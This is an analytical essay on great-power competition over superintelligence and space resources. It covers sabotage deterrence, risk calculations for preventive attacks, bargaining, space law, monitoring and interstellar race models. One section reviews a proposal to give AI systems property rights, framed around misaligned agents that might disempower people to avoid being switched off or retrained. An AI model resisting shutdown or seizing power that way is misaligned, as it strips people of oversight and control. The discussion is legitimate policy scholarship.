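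Hendrycks and Khoja regard such a bid for dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They are answering *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. On Walzer's test, whether sabotage counts as self-defence would depend on what the targeted country meant to do with its AI. But the commitment problem supports Hendrycks and Khoja's position, because even a country with peaceful intentions couldn't prove that it would keep them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to this race and describes commitment problems as an especially important source of danger.

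Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This reply is convincing for attacks that do visible damage, but less so when a state has to act on a forecast, before anything has gone wrong.

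The forecast might also be mistaken. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state could count its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Each side would know that a false alarm might lead the other to attack, which would give both a reason to attack first. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that deterrence would fail under these conditions.

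Analysts disagree about whether the attacks would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, poorly protected secrets and fragile supply chains. Both could be right, since it is easier to disrupt an AI programme for a few months than to end it. Even a limited attack could be very dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

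Rehman and colleagues object that a country that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what successful sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope to escape it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because a country that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. For their purposes, the arrangement also only has to last some years, until states can agree on better ways to check each other's work.

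Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, there is a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but multiplying them gives only about a 25% chance that all three steps happen, even though each is likely on its own.

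Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and make their own societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage.

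The disagreement is largely about how a race would go. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could take over. If that is right, threats of sabotage would risk a war to prevent a takeover that wasn't going to happen. But if a small lead can quickly become an overwhelming one, nobody could later stop a leader with well-protected data centres.

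### Denying a rival what it needs

A power might instead try to keep its rival from leaving Earth. On Forethought's estimates, filling the orbits around Earth with debris probably wouldn't achieve this. It would also be a very poor way to delay one rival, because the debris would spread around the whole planet and endanger everyone's launches, including those of the country responsible. It wouldn't stop a rival that already had a self-sufficient industry in space. It would also destroy satellites used to detect missile launches and verify arms-control agreements, and Forethought thinks losing those could make a nuclear first strike more tempting.

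Refusing to sell a rival chips, machinery or launches is much gentler than using force. It kills nobody directly, and a government can reverse it. But it can also give the rival a reason to attack soon, before shortages weaken it. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders knew their navy would eventually run out of fuel, and this was a major reason they attacked that December.

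### How much risk would be worth taking?

A simple calculation can show how much danger someone should accept to stop a rival. The numbers here are only illustrations. Let p be the chance that the rival excludes everyone else, and let r be the worth of the rival's future relative to ours, which counts as 1. If nobody acts, the expected loss is

L = p(1 − r)

Now suppose that action succeeds with chance s and otherwise leaves the danger unchanged, but has a chance c of causing a catastrophe that destroys all future value. The future is then worth (1 − c)(1 − (1 − s)L) on average, compared with 1 − L if nobody acts. Acting helps only if

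c < sL/(1 − (1 − s)L)

With p at 0.3 and s at 0.5, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is as follows.

| Worth of the rival's future (r) | Expected loss if nobody acts (L) | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 60% | 43% |
| 0 (worthless) | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The answer depends heavily on r, and people disagree widely about its value. Someone who thinks the rival's future would be half as good as ours could accept an 8% risk of catastrophe to prevent it. Someone who thinks it would be 90% as good should accept no more than about 1.5%, a limit that could easily rule out attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

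Even the 8% figure is generous, because it assumes that a failed attack leaves the rival no more dangerous. If failure made the rival angrier and raised the chance of it excluding everyone from 30% to 50%, the acceptable risk would fall to about 3%. If failure raised that chance to 60%, attacking wouldn't help even if it carried no risk of catastrophe.

If the rival expects others to stop it, it also has reason to hide its work, skip safety checks and launch early, before anyone attacks. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor pushed Iraq into a more determined and secret effort to build nuclear weapons. A rival in space could do worse than hide by sending out its probes at once, so a policy of stopping such launches might cause the first one.

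The chance of misjudging a rival's intentions also reduces the acceptable risk. If only a third of the projects that look like bids for dominance really are, p falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the acceptable risk at r = 0.5 falls to about 2.6%. Both sides can do the same calculation. If each values the other's future at half its own, and each takes an 8% risk to stop the other, the chance of catastrophe is about 16%, slightly more than the 15% that either expected to lose by doing nothing.

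A preventer that succeeded might itself become a threat. To stop every dangerous launch, it would have to watch everyone who could build a rocket and be able to overpower all of them. It would then be close to a singleton, with the same chance to shut others out that it had denied its rival. If there were a one in five chance that it would shut others out and build a future half as good as the shared one, that alone would lower the acceptable risk from 8% to about 3%. The preventer could promise to hold back its own expansion too, but the others would have no more reason to believe this promise than they had to believe the rival's.

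The calculation leaves out rights. Bombing a launch site might kill a thousand innocent engineers, yet their deaths count for almost nothing in the formula compared with the future of the galaxy. Any retaliation short of a global catastrophe also counts for almost nothing. Many people would say that the engineers have a right not to be killed for what their employer might do later, whatever the expected benefit. They could much more easily accept sabotage that destroyed only machines. A positive result from the formula is therefore at most a necessary condition for using force.

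### Giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider powerful AI agents whose goals differ from ours. People may want to switch such agents off or retrain them, and the agents may want to prevent this by disempowering people. Each side then has reason to strike first. As an alternative to conflict, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them.

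A small table with invented payoffs shows how this might work. Each number is what one side gets, depending on what both do.

| One side's choice | The other keeps the peace | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3 rather than 2 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. With trade, an attacker loses future business worth more than anything it could seize, so a side that expects peace should stay peaceful. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so mutual fear could start a conflict even between sides that would both benefit from peace. Rights would help most if each side could see that the other valued the trade.

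Salib and Goldstein think a simple promise never to switch AI systems off would work less well than trade, because people would often gain by breaking it and the AI systems would know that. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to behave, since someone who breaks one contract loses the chance to make thousands more.

This proposal is promising while AI systems still need things from people. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could benefit from hiring them, as long as it had more valuable uses for its own time. But it might eventually gain more by taking the land and energy that people use, and a weak AI that promises to respect property can't guarantee that it will still do so when it is strong. Property rights might even help AI systems become strong sooner, because they could invest their earnings and come to own much of the economy. The proposal is therefore better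 at preventing an early war than at solving the commitment problem permanently.

Property rules would be more durable if many AI systems with different goals relied on the same courts to protect what they owned. An AI that broke the rules would then threaten the others as well as us. States and companies might respond to similar incentives. A company that expects its rivals to destroy its mines has good reason to send its machines beyond their reach as soon as it can. It could wait to send them if it had a secure claim to some of the asteroids.

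## Agreeing on limits or shares

Two rivals with very different aims might both get nearly everything they want from space, because there is so much of it. If they race, each risks ending up with nothing. Before anyone leaves, they could instead agree on how long everyone will wait or what share each will get.

### What two rivals could gain from a deal

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a hypothetical society in which most people want a much better version of ordinary life, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. By Ord's count, the utilitarians would give up one of about 20 billion galaxies, and the majority would still have 250 billion stars. Both groups would think the future almost as good as it could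 be.

This deal works because the majority has little use for a second galaxy. *Moral Trade* describes a smaller bargain of the same kind, in which Paul gives up meat and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in return. Both think the exchange makes the world better, because Victoria cares much more about animals than Paul does, and he cares more about poverty than she does.

Rivals could also make a deal if they want resources at different times. A mining company that wants metal this century has little interest in other galaxies, and people who worry about the far future may not mind losing a few asteroids. The company could start mining at once in return for supporting a long ban on probes to other stars.

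Even rivals who want the same things can gain from a deal if they dislike risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) supposes that the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would control one. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

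Suppose both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. To a country with a chance p of winning, the race is then worth the same as a guaranteed

G = 10,000^p

units. At even odds this is only 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 is fifty times better. As the odds become more lopsided, the leader demands more.

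| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least the follower should accept | Would an even split suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | Yes |
| 92% | 4,786 | 2.1 | Only just |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No |

Some deal is possible as long as the leader isn't certain to win, but a follower who waits until the leader is 99% sure of winning can get at most 880 units. Forethought therefore thinks that rivals must make such deals early, before it is clear who will win, if they are to make them at all.

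In the example, the countries could agree on a split even if both were very overconfident. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would insist on at least 1,585 units, and 10,000 would easily cover both demands. An even split would fail only if both put their chances above about 92%.

Rivals who don't mind gambling have much less reason to share. If twice the resources are twice as good to them, an even chance of 10,000 units or one is worth slightly more than the guaranteed 5,000 from an even split. They would gain from sharing only by avoiding the damage a contest would do. If a contest destroyed a fifth of the prize, the gamble would be worth about 4,000 units, and both rivals should prefer to share. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for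 everything.

Most governments probably dislike gambling with their survival, but a misaligned AI that wanted as many copies of something as possible might not mind it. Forethought suggests that once people grew rich enough to have all the comfort they could use, they might turn to wants that are never satisfied, such as owning more galaxies than anyone else. That possible change is another reason to bargain early.

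Similar values don't necessarily make bargaining easier. Two people who want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have little to trade, because each wants the same galaxies for a purpose the other thinks worthless. Either might do better bargaining with an environmentalist. Some rivals could share resources instead of dividing them. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society whose members had both.

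### How threats can spoil a bargain

Bargaining also creates a reason to make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would use for things he thinks are worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, the result is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise very good future. Suppose that, on Bob's view, a given amount of matter and energy can produce a hundred times as much bad as good. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good that the other 99% could achieve. Even if no threat were ever carried out, people too decent to make threats might still lose most of what they owned to people who do make them.

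Refusing a deal isn't always a threat of this kind. A country that says it will race unless it gets 60% of the resources would have reason to race anyway, whereas Alice's only reason to mistreat animals is to frighten Bob. Negotiators can hardly avoid giving more to countries that would do well in a race. But if they also reward people like Alice, others will acquire the means to do harm so that they can get concessions for not using them.

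An agreement should therefore protect against extortion before it divides anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill would make significant sacrifices to prevent extortion, but they have not studied the problem in depth. They aren't sure that any system for preventing it would be both stable and acceptable to everyone, which is a serious gap in the case for bargaining.

### What to settle early, and what to leave open

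Early deals conflict with the idea of a long reflection, because the rivals need to agree while they are still uncertain who will win, which is also when they know least about what they should want. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that people could commit to enormously important terms before they are wise enough to do so, and then be unable to earn back what they signed away.

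Rivals could reduce the conflict by agreeing on how to divide resources before they agree on how to use them. For example, two countries could agree to equal shares of the galaxies and spend the next thousand years deciding what to do with them. They could also set an expiry date for the agreement, or divide only some resources, such as sunlight within the solar system. These limits would make a mistake less harmful, but would also give the weaker side less security.

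Agreeing on a delay is simpler than agreeing on shares, and on Ord's figures a delay would lose very little. But the parties would have to decide what happens when it ends. If a fifty-year ban is followed by a race, everyone will spend the fifty years preparing for it, and the best-prepared country will have good reason to end the ban early. A ban would be more stable if the parties also agreed in advance on shares that would take effect automatically when it expired.

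A deal between the two strongest countries could also be unjust to everyone else. If the United States and China each took half the reachable universe, an agreement that people in Nigeria or Brazil never signed would permanently shut them out, and to them the two countries together would be the rival. Forethought adds that when few people hold power, it is less likely that at least one of them has good moral views to bring to the bargaining.

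### What the law allows

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty also leaves all countries free to explore and use space, and makes each government responsible for what its companies do there.

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who digs up part of an asteroid may keep it. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the water. Opponents reply that taking the material appropriates the asteroid, especially if little of it is left. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens to own, use and sell resources they recover in space, but disclaims any American sovereignty over the places where those resources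 are found. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the resources of the Moon and the other bodies in the solar system to be the common heritage of mankind, and requires its members to set up an international system for managing them once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

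The American view has since gained ground through the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020. The Accords state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They had 63 signatories in April 2026 and 76 by late September, which according to NASA (2026) was nearly two thirds of the countries that had signed the Outer Space Treaty. In October NASA welcomed Vietnam as the 78th. China and Russia have not joined. *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) explains that the Accords apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security.

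These rules don't limit how much anyone may take or how quickly. They also don't divide up the Sun's energy, restrict machines that copy themselves, or stop anyone from sending probes to other stars. A company could surround the Sun with collectors without claiming any territory, because it would own the collectors but not their orbits. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to consult each other before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, so a country that lost sunlight could demand talks, but no international body could order the company to stop.

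Under the American statute, a company dismantling Mercury would own each tonne of metal it extracted, but it would eventually use up the planet, which looks very much like appropriation. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify how much mining counts as appropriation. A country that expected to lose the argument could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. If its industry in space was doubling every year, it would be bound by the rules for only one more doubling.

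### Who would have to agree

Companies are already planning much larger projects in orbit than any that existed when the treaty was written. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres. Google has announced plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and a Chinese company, ADA Space, launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025. These satellites are built in factories on Earth and can't copy themselves, so they are a long way from a Dyson swarm. Still, the FCC mainly regulates communications and isn't responsible for deciding how much of space one company should control.

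An agreement among a few parties would cover nearly all launches. SpaceX made about 165 Falcon launches in 2025, roughly half of the world's launches to orbit, and China made about 90. China is developing reusable rockets to catch up. Two of them, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but neither booster survived its landing attempt. As cheap launches spread, more countries and companies will be able to break an agreement.

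America's current lead in rocket launches could make a deal harder to reach, because a country that expects to win has less reason to share. But that lead doesn't guarantee winning a race that automated industry might decide. On the assumptions in the table, American leaders should prefer an equal split even if they put their chances of winning at 80%.

### What other countries could see

Countries won't keep an agreement for long unless they can tell whether others are keeping it too. Launches are easy to spot, since missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. Monitoring gets much harder once a single payload can build everything else from local material, because the rival no longer needs to launch anything from Earth.

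Solar collectors near Mercury's orbit would be detectable by their heat. A thin, dark sheet facing the Sun there would reach about 260°C and glow in infrared. If the collectors converted a third of the sunlight into usable energy, about 6,300 square kilometres of them, a square 80 kilometres on a side, would match all the energy humanity uses. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a project starting with one square kilometre could reach that area in less than ten years. The collectors would then give off roughly a three-thousandth as much heat as Mercury, enough for a good infrared telescope to detect.

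However, the telescope would have to look very close to the Sun. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun in our sky, and NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope NASA is building to find dangerous asteroids, will look no closer than 45 degrees. Monitors would probably need their own telescope, perhaps in an orbit inside Earth's.

Dimming of the Sun would reveal a swarm too late. A swarm that blocked 0.1% of the Sun's light would dim it only about as much as its brightness varies over the 11-year solar cycle, but would already give its owner an enormous lead.

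JordanStone's idea of turning the collectors to hide them from telescopes on Earth would reduce the power they collect. A flat collector that faces the Sun squarely is edge-on to the Earth only briefly in each orbit, so it would often have to turn partly away from the Sun to stay hidden. Telescopes elsewhere could still see it.

JordanStone's critics are probably right that nobody could keep such a project secret if it needed hundreds of thousands of people, as Apollo did. But if machines did most of the work, far fewer people could leak it. Other countries might also see the whole project without understanding its purpose, because mining Mercury for metal and building a swarm would use much the same equipment at first. A company might even start mining before it had decided whether to build a swarm.

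An agreement could limit things that inspectors can count, whatever their owner intends to do with them. It might cap the total area of solar collectors and the amount of self-copying machinery, and ban any spacecraft fast enough to reach another star. The Outer Space Treaty already allows some inspection, since members may visit each other's equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis. That would cover a factory on Mercury but not the collectors in orbit.

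AI companies already disagree about how to measure AI capability when setting limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each one. They favour measuring capability mainly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the search for a shared measure but noting that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan's figures show that a limit on text prediction alone would have caught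 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure and might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

A rival could evade a cap on collectors by getting more energy from each square kilometre or building reactors instead. Negotiators would need several measures and a way to revise them as technology changed.

### Making rivals keep their word

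No government can enforce a deal between great powers, so a side that became strong enough could break it, which is the commitment problem again. Forethought suggests that rivals could prevent either side from gaining such an advantage by growing at the same pace. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations before they became large ones. This could work if each side can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future to value continued cooperation.

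How closely the two sides need to watch each other depends on how fast a cheat could grow. Suppose two equal powers agree to let their industries in space double once a year, but one secretly doubles every four months. After a year, the cheat would have four times its rival's industry. Inspections every three months would catch it with a lead of about 41%, which the honest side might still make up. If the cheat could double every month, its lead after three months would be nearly seven to one.

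Cold War arms control is a partial model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons and checked compliance partly by counting each other's missiles from satellites. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they also limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Rivals in space might likewise agree to leave their collectors unprotected. But the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, and a similar withdrawal in space could be disastrous if one side could then grow beyond the other's reach.

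Forethought also hopes that countries could build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the countries themselves. Such systems might verify compliance without revealing other secrets. Nobody has tested anything like this between great powers, and an early deal would have to rely on it almost immediately.

All of these methods work best before anyone leaves the solar system. Suppose a ship escapes at speed v₁, and a faster ship sets out after it h years later at speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The pursuer catches up after travelling

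d = h × v₁v₂/(v₂ − v₁)

light years. If the fugitive travels at 80% of light speed and has a ten-year lead, a pursuer at 99% catches it about 42 light years away. If the fugitive can manage 99% and the pursuer 99.9%, the chase covers about 1,100 light years. And if both can get equally close to the speed of light, it never ends.

Distance would also delay news of a violation. If a colony ten light years away launched an illegal probe, Earth would learn of it ten years later. A probe travelling directly away from Earth at 80% of light speed would by then be 18 light years from Earth, and a pursuer leaving Earth at 99% of light speed would need another 95 years to reach it. An inspector could instead refuse permission before the launch.

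In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens when powerful groups try to constrain weaker ones in space. They conclude, on very general assumptions, that competing groups will most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand massively and claim as many resources as they can.

A group that fled into space would endanger an agreement to delay expansion. It might do little harm if it only wanted to be left alone, but the authorities couldn't be sure that it wouldn't use what it found to build something dangerous. If it sent thousands of ships in different directions, the authorities would have to catch every one. They might decide that the only safe course was to occupy every place the group could reach, which would start the expansion that the agreement was meant to delay.

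The usual alternative to chasing offenders is to send law enforcement with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that would prevent crimes, because offenders would be too far away to punish. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Settlers could live as they liked as long as they respected property rights and did not destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering.

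*A nightwatchman on every probe* calls for 100% reliability and accepts that nobody can achieve this today, though backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might help. With one enforcer in each of 20 billion galaxies, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for each would mean about 20 failures, and a single group that escaped control could send out its own probes. The enforcers would also have to apply today's code for billions of years. If people could amend the code, they could correct mistakes, but a future ruler could also turn every enforcer to other purposes.

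Any treaty would also impose its delay on people who never signed it. Its members would be more justified in stopping non-signers if they first offered them a fair share, but some non-signers would want independence more than any share.

Negotiating a ban, like threatening force, could prompt a company to launch its probes early. Governments would therefore need to control launches of such probes before announcing a planned ban, or reach an agreement well before anyone could build the probes.

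## How a race to the stars would go, and what it would cost

A company that launched its probes early to escape a ban might still arrive second, because a faster ship that leaves later can overtake a slower one. The advantage of going first depends on what determines the ships' speed and whether the others can respond. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) examines both questions for two groups that start from the same place.

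### Why the richer side would arrive first

Sandberg imagines groups whose technology has gone as far as physics allows. They can turn matter entirely into energy, aim accurately over any distance, and build self-replicating probes, but nothing travels faster than light. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because an owner could burn up the star's resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off than before.

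Each group has a fixed mass to spend, so it can launch many slow probes or a few fast ones. If it makes a fraction f of the mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, they travel at

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. This follows from relativity. The total energy of a moving probe is its energy at rest divided by √(1 − v²/c²), and the launch puts the group's whole budget into the probes, so f/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1. A group that makes nine tenths of its mass into probes can send them at only 44% of light speed. With half, they reach 87%, and with a tenth, 99.5%.

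Suppose one group has 80 units of mass and its rival has 20. Each builds 10 units of probes and sends them to the same stars on the same day. The richer group's probes travel at 99.2% of light speed and the poorer group's at 87%. At a star 1,000 light years away, the richer group arrives after 1,008 years and the poorer group after 1,155. The richer group also arrives first at every other star, so a fourfold advantage in resources wins it all of them.

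The poorer group might do better by choosing fewer targets. If it built only one unit of probes, they would travel at 99.9% of light speed and could win a tenth of the stars. But if the richer group knew which stars these were, it could send even faster probes to them and still have enough energy to launch its other probes at 98.8%.

Secrecy would change the result. If the richer group didn't know which tenth its rival had chosen, it would have to beat 99.9% of light speed everywhere. That would take more than 200 units of mass, and it has only 80. Sandberg therefore expects surprise and partly random choices of target to matter a great deal. A weaker group has little hope unless it can hide its plans, in which case it may win a few places it badly wants.

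The richer group's advantage also disappears if both reach the same top speed. Gas between the stars heats a fast probe, and a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster. The fuel needed to stop sets another limit. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 99.5% of light speed must weigh about 20 times as much as the cargo it delivers.

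With less advanced engines, this common limit might come much sooner. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes that relied on fusion rockets to stop could not go much faster than 80% of light speed. A rival with 1% of a Dyson swarm's power would need 25 days, instead of six hours, to launch its fleet. But its probes would be just as fast as the swarm owner's, so if it started a month earlier, it would arrive first everywhere.

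JordanStone's view that whoever won the contest for the Sun would also win the contest for the stars is therefore only partly right. Control of the Sun would let the winner launch faster ships as long as energy limited their speed. Once engines or interstellar gas set the limit, the winner would have to launch first or stop its rivals from launching.

### When leaving later means arriving sooner

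While ships are still improving, a group can arrive sooner by waiting. Suppose a ship could leave today at speed v₁, or d years from now at a higher speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. For a journey of L light years, waiting pays if

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is 4.37 light years away. A ship travelling at 10% of light speed would take 43.7 years to get there, and one travelling at 20% would take half as long. It is therefore worth waiting for the faster ship if it will be ready within about 22 years.

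For a galaxy a billion light years away, a much smaller improvement in speed justifies a much longer wait. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, travelling at 81% of light speed instead of 80% would save about 15 million years. Another year of research would be worthwhile if it made the ship 20 centimetres per second faster. For the trip to Alpha Centauri at 10% of light speed, a year of research would have to make the ship about 2.3% faster.

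A short head start is less valuable than it looks. If a rival sends ships in every direction at 80% of light speed, and another group follows 1,000 years later at 81%, the second group's ships would overtake the rival's after 64,800 light years. The rival would reach much of the Milky Way first, but it would reach Andromeda nearly 38,000 years after the second group.

Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stopped improving. The richer group would then win, as in the first example. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave early and in secret.

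Hanson's 1998 model of settlers competing for speed gives another reason not to rush. While industry at home is growing quickly, resources invested there will produce many more ships later. If industry were doubling every year, a group that stayed one more year could launch twice as much. In the cases Hanson could solve, the fastest settlers don't leave until industrial growth begins to slow. So even people who care only about winning the race might spend its early years building factories at home, and their rivals might not be able to tell whether they were being patient or preparing to launch.

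### Taking the nearby stars first

A group can also gain speed by settling nearby stars and using their resources to launch again. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years if it went straight there. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for the rest of the trip, it can arrive after 214 years.

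This works because the volume the rival can reach grows with the cube of time. After ten years at 55% of light speed, it could have taken everything within 5.5 light years. At the density Sandberg assumes, that is nearly three solar systems' worth of resources, more than three times what the leader started with. If the rival gathered resources for less than seven years, it wouldn't gain enough extra speed to win, and after 40 years it would be too late.

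The example leaves out the time needed to turn a newly settled star into a launch site. Sandberg acknowledges that this could defeat the strategy, and mentions an earlier estimate of about 40 years. With that delay, the rival would arrive after 254 years and lose the race. But in a race to a galaxy two million light years away, the leader would take 2.4 million years, and a delay of 40 years would hardly matter. The strategy is therefore much better for reaching other galaxies than stars a few hundred light years away.

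The leader could use the same strategy, and Sandberg calls failing to do so a major mistake. Stopping is useful even without a competitor, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light could reach about 4 billion light years. If it stopped every billion years to speed up again, it could reach about 7.5 billion, a range that includes more than six times as many galaxies.

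This weakens the comforting result about Andromeda. A rival with a 1,000-year head start could use the nearest few thousand stars to build better ships than its original ones, and a follower at 81% of light speed would then never catch up. Losing the nearby stars could mean losing the distant galaxies too, unless the follower was already close to the highest possible speed.

### What waiting alone could cost

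A group that waits by itself therefore risks much more than the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries away. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a rival will leave first, the chance that one does so within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Chance each year that a rival leaves | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
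| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The expected loss is this chance multiplied by the share of the future that the waiting group would then lose. If the rival took half of that future, a 63% chance would mean an expected loss of about 32%. Cosmic expansion would put only two parts in 10 million out of reach over the same period, so the expected loss from the rival's expansion would be more than a million times as large. Even if the rival took just one galaxy in a million, the expected loss would be about three times the loss from cosmic expansion.

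These probabilities are invented, and a real risk wouldn't stay constant. It would be almost zero until somebody could build the probes, and might then rise to near certainty within a few years. A thousand-year wait that began today would probably include both periods.

Waiting would also have to bring much larger benefits if only one group did it. If everybody waited, 1,000 years of reflection would only have to make the future better by one part in five million to be worthwhile. A group that waited alone would have an expected loss of 32%, so reflection would have to make what remained about 46% more valuable. That is possible if people are badly mistaken about what matters.

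Even if the rival's future were 90% as good as ours, the expected loss would be about 3%, far more than we would lose to cosmic expansion.

A group that waited while its rival didn't would lose less if it kept its own probes ready and could see others launch. Suppose that, of the two groups with 80 and 20 units of mass, the richer one launches ten years after its rival. Its ships would overtake the rival's after about 68 light years. It would lose roughly 5,000 of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, as long as the rival couldn't quickly use them to launch faster ships. A much weaker group would also lose little by waiting, because it would lose an open race anyway, though it would give up the chance of a surprise.

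Self-restraint is most dangerous when rivals are evenly matched or everyone's ships are already as fast as they can be, because a small head start could then decide the race. Keeping a fleet ready might reduce the danger, but no one else could tell that fleet from one that was about to leave.

### Rivals from other worlds

No agreement among people on Earth could make aliens wait. Whether this matters depends on how far away they are. Sandberg suggests that if there are λ expanding civilisations in each unit of volume, the distance that matters is about

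λ^(−1/3)

If there were one civilisation in every cube a billion light years across, the formula would give a distance of a billion light years, and the nearest civilisation would typically be about 550 million light years away. Sandberg advises concentrating on galaxies at roughly the distance the formula gives. Much closer galaxies are probably still free, but there are relatively few of them, and aliens would probably have taken much more distant ones before we arrived. If civilisations are too rare ever to meet, aliens give us no reason to hurry.

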